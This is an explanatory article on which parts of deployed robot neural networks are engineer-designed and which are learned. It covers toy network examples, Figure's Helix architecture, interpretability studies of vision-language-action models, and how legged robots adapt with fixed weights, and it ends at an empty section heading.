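# Learned and designed structure in the neural networks of deployed robots

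## What is designed and what is learned in a robot's neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers into another through many small, connected calculations. In a robot, the input numbers come from cameras, joint sensors and often a spoken or typed instruction, and the output numbers control the motors. Engineers design the network's layout, and a training procedure then sets the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it, which nobody writes by hand. So when a robot does something surprising, it is reasonable to ask whether somebody designed the behaviour or the robot learned it in training, and whether anything inside the robot has changed since delivery.

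The basic part of a network is the unit, which multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. One common function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A weight sets how strongly one unit affects another, and training changes it. A unit's activation is its value at a given moment, which changes with the input. The architecture, or wiring, is the layout of the units and their possible connections. In robotics, "architecture" also covers how several networks join into one system.

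A policy is a network that turns a robot's observations into actions. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write it as π(A | o), with time indices omitted here. This is the probability of each possible sequence of actions A given an observation o, which consists of camera images, an instruction and readings from the robot's joints. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) uses a narrow definition that excludes systems in which a vision-language network only picks from a list of ready-made skills. Developers usually start a VLA from a network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further to produce actions. Most recent VLAs have between 3 and 7 billion parameters, by Kadam and Parsa's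 count, and nearly all of those parameters are weights.

Training begins with random weights or with weights from an earlier model. The training program feeds the network an example and measures the error with a formula called the loss. It then calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and goes on to the next example. After training, developers save the weights and copy them to robots. The weights normally stay fixed during deployment, while the activations change at every step.

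### A network small enough to check by hand

Take an invented network with two inputs, a number c from a camera and a number i from an instruction. Between input and output sit two hidden units. The output is

v1·ReLU(a1·c + b1·i) + v2·ReLU(a2·c + b2·i)

The weights a1 and a2 connect the camera's number to the two hidden units, b1 and b2 connect the instruction's number to them, and v1 and v2 connect the hidden units to the output. If all six weights are 0.1 and both inputs are 1, each hidden unit has the value 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 and adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to the output, for a total of 0.04. Changing either input to 0 lowers the output to 0.02, so the camera and the instruction affect it equally.

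Now suppose that training leaves a1 and v1 at 1 and the other four weights at 0. With both inputs on, the output is 1. It stays at 1 if the instruction is removed but falls to 0 if the camera input is removed. The network still has the same two hidden units and six connections as before training, but the instruction no longer has any effect. (Some full-size robot policies also underuse their instructions; see the next section.) Because the connection with weight b1 still exists, more training could raise that weight again.

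This small network helps clarify the phrase "new pathway", which people use for quite different events. Sometimes they mean a new connection. Adding a third hidden unit, v3·ReLU(a3·c + b3·i), would add three connections, which is a structural change. It need not affect behaviour, because the output stays exactly the same if v3 is zero.

Others mean a changed weight on an existing connection. Doubling all six weights in the starting network, from 0.1 to 0.2, raises the output from 0.04 to 0.16. Removing either input still halves the output, because the two inputs contribute equally, as before.

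A "new pathway" can also mean a new route for information through existing connections. Raising b1 from 0 to 1 in the trained network makes the output 2 when both inputs are on and 1 when only one is, so the instruction affects the result again through a connection that already existed. The word pathway is best kept for this meaning, a route by which information in the network affects its output. A new pathway then doesn't require a new connection, and a new connection that doesn't affect the output isn't a pathway.

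### Four meanings of "original programming"

Helix 02, built by the California humanoid robot company Figure, controls a robot's entire body down to the individual fingers. Engineers divided it into three tiers, although Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* calls it "a single neural system". System 2 interprets the scene and the instruction, such as "Carry the bowls to the counter", and produces latents, lists of numbers that represent the current goal. System 1 combines the latents with images from the head and palm cameras, readings from fingertip touch sensors and the state of the joints to set a target for every joint 200 times a second. System 0 turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot on its feet.

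Helix 02 has less programming than its predecessors in the everyday sense of code that a person wrote line by line. Figure says that System 0, a network of 10 million parameters, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++, but it gives no side-by-side test of the old and new controllers. The robot still needs ordinary code to read the sensors, run each network on schedule and send commands to the motors.

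The architecture is also a form of programming, in that people decide it before training and it limits what training can do. System 0 senses only the state of the joints and the motion of the robot's base. It has no camera input, so training can't make it respond directly to the sight of a wet floor. Visual information can reach it only through the targets from System 1.

Engineers also design the training objective, the formula that defines success. Figure trained System 0 to track recorded human movement rather than writing separate reward formulas for walking, turning, crouching and reaching, and the network learned balance and posture by doing so. The original Helix of 2025, which controlled only the upper body, had a simpler objective. Figure's *Helix* describes a standard regression loss, which penalises the distance between the network's actions and those in the training examples.

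The last sense of "programming" is the training data. System 0 learned from more than 1,000 hours of human motion, converted to the robot's joints. It trained in more than 200,000 parallel simulations, whose conditions the engineers varied at random. The original Helix learned from about 500 hours of people controlling robots remotely. A separate vision-language model, rather than a person, wrote the matching instructions used as training text. Figure showed it clips and asked what instruction would have led to the action in each one.

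Whether a behaviour was programmed can depend entirely on whether one means the code, the architecture or the training data. In Figure's four-minute dishwasher video, the robot closes a drawer with its hip. Since the controller is learned, there is probably no line of code about hips and drawers. The architecture allows the movement because System 1 controls every joint. Figure does not say whether any demonstration included it. If an operator demonstrated the movement, it was programmed through the data; otherwise, training on other movements produced it. The video also doesn't show how reliable the behaviour is. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that the company gave no error rates or number of attempts, and that nobody outside the company knows how the robot would perform in a different kitchen.

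The division of labour in Helix 02 looks roughly like this:

| Part | What engineers chose | What training set |
|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Its job (scenes, language, goals) and its output, latents for System 1 | The weights, and with them what the numbers in a latent stand for |
| System 1 | A transformer (a common network design), its sensors and joints, the rate of 200 Hz | The weights that lead from images, touch and goals to joint targets |
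| System 0 | 10 million parameters, its inputs and outputs, the rate of 1 kHz, the motion-tracking objective | The weights that coordinate force, posture and balance |

The latents are the hardest part of the network to classify as designed or learned. Engineers decided that System 2 should pass numbers to System 1, but they did not specify what those numbers mean. The systems developed that code during training. Engineers also decide which weights training can change. In the original Helix, Figure let the training signal pass back through the latent into System 2, so errors in System 1's movements changed the weights of both systems. Figure's account of Helix 02 still includes the latents but does not explain how the company trained them. Other developers deliberately block the signal. Kadam and Parsa describe a method called knowledge insulation, which stops the training signal from a new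 action module before it reaches the vision-language network, because an untrained module can damage what that network has already learned.

Figure relies heavily on data to program its robots. Its *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* reports that the model that had folded towels and sorted packages learned to load a dishwasher with "just new data", and *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* makes the same claim for cleaning a living room. People still direct this learning by choosing the data, and their choices matter. *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* reports that 8 hours of well-curated demonstrations were enough for a flexible package-handling policy.

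A test of the successor system, Helix 2.5, gives some idea of how much the learned part can affect performance. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure trained two policies with the same architecture, settings and task data. One started from random weights, and the other from weights already trained on Index, the company's collection of data on human behaviour. In blind evaluations with places and objects absent from the task data, the policy that started from random weights completed 9% of trials and the pretrained one 56%. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task without human intervention for safety. These are company figures without independent peer review, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. If they hold up, the gap comes from the starting weights and the data used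 to train them, because everything else was the same. The experiment could not measure how much the shared architecture contributed to either score.

### What can change, and who decides

If a robot behaves differently this week than it did last week, the network's activations, weights or wiring may have changed, or the code around the network may have. Changes in any of these can produce similar behavior.

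Activations change constantly without anyone's approval, and they can let a signal through or block it while every weight stays fixed. If a1 and v1 in the two-input network are 1, b1 is −1 and the rest are 0, the camera's signal passes through when the instruction is off, and the output is 1. Turning the instruction on brings the hidden unit's sum to zero, so the output also falls to zero. When the instruction is turned off again, the output returns to 1. The network has learned nothing from this and keeps no trace of it.

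A robot's weights usually change when a developer runs more training, and each change lasts until the next one. Figure tested its Helix 2.5 robots in 30 homes with one saved set of weights for each task and, as Infobae reports, made no adjustment for any home or object. A robot in the thirtieth home had therefore learned nothing from the other 29, and anything it did differently there came from what its sensors picked up.

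Wiring usually changes when engineers release a new version. One example is GR00T, NVIDIA's line of openly released models for humanoid robots. According to Kadam and Parsa's summary of the release notes, NVIDIA doubled the action module to 32 layers in version N1.6 and cut it back to 16 in N1.7. In N1.6, NVIDIA also made the top four layers of the vision-language network trainable, after keeping that network frozen in N1.5. This let training adjust more weights but added no connections. Some experimental networks add and remove connections by rule, without an engineer changing the design.

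The surrounding code can change a robot's behaviour without changing the network. Large VLAs run only a few times a second, so they output actions in chunks, and a simple robot stops after each chunk to wait for the next. Kadam and Parsa describe a remedy called Real-Time Chunking, in which the model computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. The software holds fixed the actions that the robot will complete before the new chunk is ready, and the model fills in the rest so that the two chunks join smoothly. The method works on existing policies of suitable types without retraining. Figure has used something comparable in its warehouse work, a "sport mode" that speeds up the trained policy at run time until the robot moves faster than the people who demonstrated the task. An observer could easily attribute the change to practice, although the weights are the same.

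## How training forms pathways inside fixed wiring

Most robot policies learn by gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of the loss outlined in the previous section. For a weight w, one update is

w_new = w − η · ∂L/∂w

L is the loss, and the gradient ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight w increases. The learning rate η is a small positive number that engineers choose. The training program finds the gradients for all the weights in one backward pass, from the network's output to its inputs.

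In this example, the two-input network described earlier starts with all six weights at 0.1. The camera's number c is 1 when a cup is in view, the instruction's number i is 1 when someone has asked for the cup, and an output of 1 makes the robot reach. In the first training example, both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 1. The network outputs 0.04, an error of −0.96. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for a1 is the error times v1 times c, or −0.096. With a learning rate of 0.1, a1 rises to 0.1096, and so does b1, because i is also 1. The gradient for v1 is the error times the hidden unit's value of 0.2, or −0.192, so v1 rises to 0.1192. The second hidden unit's weights change in the same way, and the output rises from 0.04 to 0.052.

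In the second training example, someone has asked for the cup but no cup is in view, and the correct output is 0. Training on this example leaves a1 and a2 unchanged, because c is 0, and lowers the other four weights. Alternating the two examples many times brings a1, a2, v1 and v2 to about 0.7 and b1 and b2 to about 0. The network now makes the robot reach for any cup in view, whether or not anyone asked for it.

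The network learned to ignore the instruction without an engineer programming it to. The training data never included a cup that nobody had asked for, so the loss never penalised reaching for one. The same wiring could also support a network that follows the instruction. If a1, v1 and a2 are 1, b1 is 0, and b2 and v2 are −1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are on. These weights fit the two training examples equally well, but gradient descent doesn't reach them from the starting weights used here.

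A policy with billions of weights can usually fit its training data in many ways. Each update depends only on the error at the output, so training can settle on any internal route that makes the error small. The data, the starting weights and the order of the examples all affect which route that is. Researchers have to look inside the trained network to find out which one it uses.

### Three ways to look inside

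A probe is a simple model, often linear, trained to predict a piece of information from a network's recorded activations. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) trained probes to identify, from a policy's activations, what kind of instruction it had received. The probes were right more than 99% of the time on late layers, although the policies often behaved the same whatever the instruction. A probe can therefore find information that the network hardly uses. A stronger test of whether the network uses the information is to remove the direction in the activations that the probe relies on and run the robot again. When Grant and colleagues did this with probes for the robot's movements, the policy failed its tasks.

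Activation patching tests cause and effect directly. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and measures how the output changes. In the cup network, each hidden unit has a value of about 0.7 when the cup is in view and 0 when it isn't. Copying the first unit's 0.7 into a run without a cup raises the output from 0 to about 0.5, so that unit carries half of the camera's effect. In the notation of Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, the effect of patching layer ℓ is

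AcP(ℓ) = M(a_ℓ ← a_ℓ^clean) − M(a_ℓ^corrupt)

M is any single number that measures the output. The clean run uses the original instruction, and the corrupt run uses an altered one.

Probes and patching both require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few ingredients at a time. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, used the form

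z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc · x)), x̂ = W_dec · z

where x is a normalised list of activations and x̂ is the reconstruction. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. In the language part of the VLA they studied, x has 2,048 numbers and k is 100. Training adjusts W_enc and W_dec to bring x̂ close to x. Each entry of z is called a feature, and researchers work out what it stands for by looking at the moments when it is most active. Many autoencoders have several times more features than the original activations have numbers, but Swann and colleagues used equally many because larger sets left more features permanently inactive.

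Swann and colleagues say on their project page that there is no theoretical guarantee that a feature will match a human concept. They therefore check whether a feature reappears when they retrain the autoencoder from a different random start, and whether changing it changes the robot's behaviour predictably.

### Maps that nobody designed

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train simulated robots to reach a point at a given distance and direction. The robots sensed only their own motion. Their networks consisted of general-purpose layers and a recurrent memory (a set of activations carried from one step to the next), with no component for building maps.

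The agents still reached the goal in about 95% of attempts in unfamiliar environments, drawing on roughly 1,000 steps of past experience. They followed walls and took shortcuts. The researchers could decode a rough map of the space an agent had explored from its memory alone, and they found units that responded to collisions. The memory also left out exploratory detours, which suggests that training led the agents to retain what was useful for reaching the goal rather than a full record of the journey.

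The engineers designed the memory, and the task rewarded anything that helped with navigation, but they didn't specify how the memory would represent space. An agent's map existed only in its activations, so the agent used the same weights to build a new map in each environment.

Researchers have since looked for similar information in VLAs. Swann and colleagues describe two such studies of OpenVLA, an open VLA. In one, Lu and colleagues used linear probes to read object positions and actions with over 90% accuracy at most layers. In the other, Molinari and colleagues looked for signs of a "world model", a representation of how the robot's surroundings change from one state to the next. These studies mostly show what information is present in the model. Grant and colleagues went further and replaced much of a policy's internal activity while the robot was moving.

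### Putting one task's activations into another

Grant and colleagues asked whether a VLA that picks up a cup is acting on the instruction and the sight of the cup, or repeating a movement towards where cups stood in training. They studied five VLAs, with 450 million to 7 billion parameters, and ACT, an 80-million-parameter policy that takes no instructions. They collected more than 420,000 rollouts (complete attempts at a task) across four simulated benchmarks and one physical arm.

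The main experiment recorded a policy's activations while the policy succeeded at task A, then placed the policy in the scene for task B, usually with the instruction for B, and at every step overwrote some of its activations with the recorded ones. In π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, the experiment overwrote activations in the action expert, the module that turns the language model's output into movements. The overwritten activations were in layers 16 and 17, the last two of the module's 18 layers, at all 50 positions that stand for upcoming actions.

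To score the result, they compared the direction of the robot's movement with the movements recorded for A and for B. The cosine of two movements is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. At each step t they calculated

Δ_t = cos(injected movement, A's movement) − cos(injected movement, B's movement)

A positive value means that the robot moved more like A. They treated values between −0.05 and 0.05 as ties and left them out. The override rate is the share of the remaining steps with a value above 0.05:

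OR = Pr[Δ_t > 0.05 | |Δ_t| > 0.05]

If the cosines are 0.9 with A and 0.3 with B, the step counts for A. If they are 0.82 and 0.80, the step is a tie and doesn't count. Excluding ties can greatly affect the override rate. Suppose that 60 of 100 steps are ties, 39 favour A and one favours B. The override rate is 39 out of 40, or 97.5%, although the robot clearly moved like A in only 39 of the 100 steps. Grant and colleagues therefore also give a rate that includes every step and is based only on whether Δ_t is above zero.

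| Policy | Episodes | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% (by gripper velocity) | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% (scored by episode) | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% (by gripper velocity) | 0.0% |
| ACT | 10 | 0.0% | not given | 70.0% |

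Including ties hardly matters for π0.5, because only 0.3% of its steps were ties. Grant and colleagues describe the 99.6% as the share of episodes in which the policy reproduced A's trajectory, although the formula works step by step. For X-VLA, 60.0% of steps were ties when measured by the direction of its actions, and including them lowers its rate from 99.8% to 39.5%. The table's rates with ties for X-VLA and GR00T are based on gripper velocity instead, and some cover fewer episodes, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. ACT's zero is uninformative because the injection had no effect on its actions.

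Moving in A's direction at most steps doesn't guarantee following A's path, so Grant and colleagues also compared whole paths for 338 of the π0.5 episodes, allowing for differences in speed. They found that 87.0% were closer to A than to B. On long tasks, only 45.8% of 24 episodes were closer to A, which they attribute to injection cutting the attempts short.

When they injected a random direction of the same size, the robot moved more like A about half the time, as expected by chance. This ruled out the explanation that any large disturbance pushes the policy into some familiar movement. The amount of training data made no difference. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations, and injection made it move like A in all 54 episodes each time.

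### The object that had moved

The same thing happened on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and the model completed those tasks in 76.2% of attempts. When the instruction was to put a plush toy in a bowl, injecting the activations for stacking blocks made the arm go for the blocks in 26 of 26 rollouts. The reverse worked in 18 of 26, and the other eight failed after the gripper couldn't hold the soft toy. Without injection, the arm never did the other task.

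They then moved the object 10–15 cm from its position in the recording and injected the activations again. In all 50 rollouts, the arm went to the old position, closed its gripper there and released. If another block was there, the arm picked it up. When two blocks had swapped places, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the action expert holds a "coordinate-bound motor program", a movement tied to fixed positions in the workspace. They give three reasons. The injected policy moves the arm toward where A's objects would have been even when the scene contains only B's, random injections don't have this effect, and the arm doesn't adjust when an object is moved. They also cite LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves objects in familiar scenes, where π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38%.

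The injection results are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem. Overwriting the last two layers of the action expert prevents the new scene from affecting the movement. Grant and colleagues report that if they also reuse the random numbers from which π0.5 starts each action, as they did on the physical arm, the output matches the recorded action exactly. The arm is then replaying a recording, and even a policy that tracked objects perfectly in normal use would move it to the old position, because the recorded activations contain the result of tracking the object when it was there.

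Grant and colleagues report that the physical policy followed the moved object when they injected nothing, and they attribute the fixed coordinates to the injected program. The experiment shows that activations late in the expert are enough to specify a movement to a particular place, but not that the policy normally determines that place without using visual input.

Blending the recorded and live activations is a more informative test, because the current scene could still have some influence. With a quarter of the recorded activations blended in, 4 of 35 episodes followed A, and with half, 34 of 35 did. When the recorded steps were shuffled, the robot still moved like A in 70–83% of episodes after the three fine-tuning runs, so much of the effect seems to be a pull towards A's location rather than a program that runs in order.

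The best evidence about normal operation comes from tests without injection. On one long task, π0.5 failed in all 25 of one run of consecutive starting layouts but succeeded in 23 of 25 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring runs. Changing the name of the object in the instruction had no statistically significant effect on where the gripper ended up. Together with the LIBERO-PRO results, this makes some dependence on trained positions likely in simulation. But it could be dependence on positions relative to the rest of the scene. Grant and colleagues did not shift the whole scene at once, which would have separated the two. (Whether anyone intended this dependence is a different question again, which a later section takes up.)

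Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's lower override rate to the way its layers alternate between the language model and the action expert, but some of the difference may come from a weaker intervention. Because of how SmolVLA's code runs, they could replace only part of what each layer passes on, while in the other models they replaced all of it.

### Steering speed, height and object choice

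Smaller changes to a network's activity can alter one aspect of a movement without changing the task. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this without training a sparse autoencoder. Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward block whose output is a sum of fixed lists of numbers, called value vectors, each multiplied by the activation of one unit. They found the words or action codes that each value vector made most likely. They then picked groups of units whose words related to "fast", "slow" or "up" and held their activations at a chosen value while the robot moved.

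In simulation with OpenVLA, the "fast" groups produced movements 27.73% larger on average than the "slow" groups. Effect sizes ranged from near zero to large, depending on the number of units changed and the size of the change. Raising the "up" units worked almost as well in the late layers alone as in all layers, and hardly at all in the early layers. Häon and colleagues also changed speed and lifting height on a physical UR5 arm. They first fine-tuned the policy on demonstrations that varied in speed or height, with instructions that didn't mention the variation, so the policy had already learned both kinds of movement.

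Nobody specified the pathway that links the word "slow" to the robot's movement. The original vision-language model learned what "slow" means from text and images. Training on robot data then taught it to produce action codes, with no feedback on what those codes mean in words. Häon and colleagues found that this training reassigned less than 25% of the feed-forward units to predicting actions, and that many of the rest kept recognisable meanings. Some of those units came to affect how the robot moved.

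Swann and colleagues found both general and very specific features in π0.5. A general feature might become active whenever the robot grasps something, in many scenes, while a very specific one responds only to a single demonstration. They labelled a sample by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest, using measures such as how many episodes a feature appears in and how often it switches on. In one language-model layer of a π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 40 tasks, 32 of the 2,044 active features were general. In the same layer of the version trained on DROID, a collection with 1,545 tasks, 104 of 2,046 were.

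By this count, the great majority of features in both versions are memorised, but the distinction between the two kinds is not sharp. One DROID feature responds most strongly to grasping chess pieces in a particular office and more weakly to chess boards elsewhere, yet the classifier must assign it to one kind or the other. Swann and colleagues attribute the difference between the two versions to the variety of the data. This is compatible with the finding that ten times more demonstrations left the override rate unchanged, since the extra demonstrations came from the same ten tasks.

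Changing individual general features altered the robot's behaviour in ways that fitted the features' apparent meaning. Grant and colleagues report that features found by Swann's group could also steer which object a physical robot chose when it had no instruction. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues looked for action-related information that a linear model can separate. Grant and colleagues report that the resulting controller changed both π0.5's grasp and its choice of object.

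These results are hard to reconcile with a policy that only replays fixed paths. They suggest that the network controls some properties of a movement separately. Not every attempt to steer a policy has worked, though. According to Grant and colleagues, *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes features whose suppression made OpenVLA and π0.5 fail more often, but reports that attempts to steer behaviour by meaning through the feed-forward blocks were unsuccessful. Breaking a policy by changing a feature is generally easier than producing a particular new behaviour.

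### How much the instruction matters

In an early version of their study, based on three models and about 25,000 rollouts, Grant and colleagues concluded that vision "completely dominates". They qualified this claim in the larger study. When they removed the instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks in which the scene usually makes the goal clear, and from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks that share one scene and differ only in the goal. Without the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96.0% of attempts on the first kind of task, but in 12.0% on the second.

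The policies therefore depend on the instruction when the scene alone doesn't show the goal, but they don't always respond to its meaning. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. The cup network behaves much the same way for a similar reason. If the scene predicts the right action throughout training, learning what the words add does little to reduce the loss.

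In October 2026 Wulff and Cangelosi published a finer-grained test of π0.5 and the newer GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instruction by replacing words with synonyms, making words more general ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing directions, naming objects that weren't in the scene, or deleting the whole text. They then patched activations in the action module to find the layers where the change made a difference.

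Both models reacted strongly when the instruction was empty or its directions were reversed. Wording the instruction more generally or naming an absent object had comparatively little effect. The weak response to absent objects fits Grant and colleagues' finding that π0.5's gripper goes to roughly the same place whichever object the instruction names. The strong response to "left" and "right" shows that the instruction does more than trigger movement.

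Wulff and Cangelosi measured how far each predicted movement was from the original demonstration. They could therefore tell that reversing "left" and "right" in the instruction changed the movement, but not whether the new movement suited the new instruction. They didn't run any robots, physical or simulated.

Their map of where language acts is more reliable for GR00T than for π0.5. Patching every layer separately takes a lot of compute, so they first used attribution patching, which estimates a patch's effect from the gradient, and then checked selected layers with real patches. The estimated and real effects correlated at 0.946 for GR00T but only 0.089 for π0.5, where the estimate had the wrong sign for reversed directions.

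### What follows from the split between language and action

Some of what researchers find inside VLAs follows from their division into a vision-language model and an action module. In π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the action module receives the instruction only through the vision-language model, so information about the goal has to be in the vision-language model first. The action module produces the movement, so damage to it has to affect the movement.

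The effect of wiring is especially visible in GR00T N1.7, whose engineers let the action module read the language model's word-related output only at every fourth layer. Wulff and Cangelosi found that altered instructions changed the module's activations in a pattern that repeats every four layers. That spacing very likely comes from the wiring. They are more cautious about attributing the overall differences between GR00T and π0.5 to architecture, because the two models differ in many other ways.

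Grant and colleagues propose a broader division of labour, in which the vision-language model selects the goal and the action expert determines the movement. On SmolVLA, injecting another task's activations into the expert gave an override rate of 78.6%, against 25.6% for the vision-language model. Injections into the expert tended to send the robot to the wrong place, while those into the vision-language model tended to make it stall. Probes also recovered much more about the physical state of the scene from the expert than from the vision-language model. On π0.5, probes identified the goal correctly 76.4% of the time from the vision-language model's best layer and 62.6% from the expert's last layer. The difference is modest, and the expert clearly has some information about the goal as well.

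The strongest evidence for the goal half comes from experiments that replaced the instruction with meaningless filler and then edited the vision-language model's activations. With a single direction added at one early layer, π0.5 succeeded in 113 of 150 episodes. It succeeded in 12 with the filler alone, 6 with a random direction added and 139 with the real instruction. Similar edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but not in OpenVLA-OFT, which handles images and words in one network and has no separate language pathway to edit. The researchers calculated each edit from runs with the real instruction in the same scene. They showed that an edit could restore a goal the policy had already learned, but did not test whether it could override a competing instruction.

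Even where the design decides which part of the network carries the goal, training decides the form the goal takes there. In π0.5, one direction works across all the positions that hold the instruction's words. In SmolVLA, the signal differs from position to position, and a single averaged direction failed in all 150 episodes. The architecture limits the possible forms. In X-VLA, for instance, the language encoder lets words and image regions influence each other, and the goal signal spreads into the image positions.

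How much a policy relies on its instruction is also largely learned. The SmolVLA trained on LIBERO completed its tasks in 89.2% of attempts with an instruction and in none of 500 attempts without one. The SmolVLA trained on MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, completed the easy tasks in 85.0% of attempts with an instruction and 82.0% without one. The two models had the same basic design, but both their training and their tasks differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. A firmer answer requires baselines such as an untrained copy, which has the same wiring but random weights.

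## How a robot adapts while its weights stay fixed

Unlike the two-input network, many robot controllers retain information from one moment to the next. This lets a robot respond differently to the same sensor reading after an experience, even though its weights have not changed.

One thing a controller can keep is a recurrent state, like the memory of the blind navigation agents. Suppose that a unit holds a number h and updates it at every step by the rule

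h_new = 0.9·h_old + 0.1·e

where e measures how far a leg fell short of its commanded position. Without a load, e and h are both 0. If a load raises e to 1 and holds it there, h rises to 0.1, then to 0.19, and after ten steps to about 0.65. If h also feeds into the motor command, the leg pushes harder the longer the load stays on. The weights 0.9 and 0.1 never change, and h fades once the load is gone.

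A controller can also have a context window, a record of the most recent observations and actions that the network receives as input at every step. Old entries drop out as new ones arrive. With an external memory, the robot's software saves records of events, or episodes, outside the network and later retrieves the ones that resemble the current situation. These records can affect behaviour months later if nobody deletes them.

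### A four-legged robot under a sandbag

*RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) used a half-second context window to help a walking robot, the Unitree A1, which weighs about 12 kg, cope with loads and slippery ground. The controller used no camera or load sensor. It could adapt because the same command moves a loaded leg differently from an unloaded one.

The controller has two networks. The policy π chooses each action:

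a_t = π(x_t, a_{t−1}, z_t)

The state x_t consists of 30 numbers: the positions and velocities of 12 joints, the body's roll and pitch, and which feet are touching the ground. The action a_t is a target angle for each joint. The eight numbers in z_t summarise the conditions, such as load and friction. On the real robot, an adaptation module φ estimates them from the last 50 states and actions:

ẑ_t = φ(x_{t−50}, …, x_{t−1}, a_{t−50}, …, a_{t−1})

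Kumar and colleagues trained both networks entirely in simulation. In the first stage, the simulator supplied 17 numbers describing the true conditions, including the mass and position of the load, the strength of each motor and the friction. A third network compressed these into z, and reinforcement learning trained this network and the policy together. These 17 numbers aren't available on a real robot, so a second stage trained φ to reproduce z from the recent history. During this stage, the simulated robot acted on φ's estimates, which were poor at first, so the training data included stumbles as well as good walking.

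There was no further training after that. On the robot, the policy runs 100 times a second and uses the latest ẑ from φ, which runs 10 times a second. Kumar and colleagues also considered a single network that turns the history directly into actions, but it walked unnaturally in simulation and could run only 10 times a second on the robot's computer.

In one trial, researchers threw a 5 kg sandbag onto the robot's back while it was walking. The body dipped, and the unusual joint readings entered the half-second history. The two plotted components of ẑ jumped, which changed the input to the policy and therefore its joint targets. The knee torque settled at a higher level, and the stride roughly regained its earlier timing. ẑ stayed at its new level because the bag was still there. The weights of both networks and the gains that convert joint targets into torques stayed the same throughout.

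If the bag fell off, the history would contain no loaded steps half a second later, and ẑ should move back toward its earlier value. The robot would adapt no faster to its hundredth sandbag than to its first. It learned in simulation how to respond to loads, and once deployed it only estimates which response it needs.

In simulated tests whose conditions changed about once every hundred steps, RMA succeeded in 73.5% of episodes. Giving the policy the true z raised this only to 76.2%, while removing the adaptation module lowered it to 52.1%. The real robot carried up to 12 kg with a high success rate, although the training loads never exceeded 6 kg. Without the module, the robot rarely fell but stopped making progress with loads above 8 kg. The real-world figures are averages of only five trials.

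### Later versions with readable estimates and longer memory

The eight numbers in z have no units, so an engineer can't read a mass from them. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) trained a module to estimate physical quantities instead, including the mass of the robot's trunk and the range of each joint. A frozen policy then acts on the estimates. The module uses readings from a window of the last 20 time steps, or 0.4 seconds. In simulation, its estimates reached the correct values within 0.4 seconds of a sudden change, about the time the old readings take to leave the window.

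Li and colleagues' real robot, a 15.7 kg Unitree Go2, kept walking with a 5 kg payload and, in another test, with one leg locked, where policies without adaptation failed. They imposed the joint limits through the motor controller and did not damage the leg. The policy had met both types of change in training. Kumar and colleagues had found that estimating physical parameters directly succeeded 56.5% of the time, which was worse than estimating z. But their direct estimator also had to estimate friction and terrain height, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

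A longer context window lets a robot use its own failures. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a policy on randomly generated simulated robots and let its memory persist from one attempt to the next. Training rewarded the total over a series of attempts, so the policy earned more reward if it used an early fall to walk better later. A six-layer version can draw on up to 896 time steps, about 18 seconds.

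On ten robot models not used in training, the policy scored 0.96 in simulation, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. After five seconds of practice it scored 0.98. The gain was largest for TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, whose score rose from 0.87 to 0.96. Liu and colleagues also recorded activations from the second layer while the policy controlled four kinds of humanoid. The activations were similar for the first second but had formed separate clusters by the fifth, so the network had come to represent which body it was controlling without any change in its weights.

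Adapting with fixed weights can look the same from the outside as updating them. The quadrotor in *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) used a weight update, adjusting to an extra 350 g by changing 100 parameters in flight, about 1% of its network's total.

### Do liquid neural networks learn on the job?

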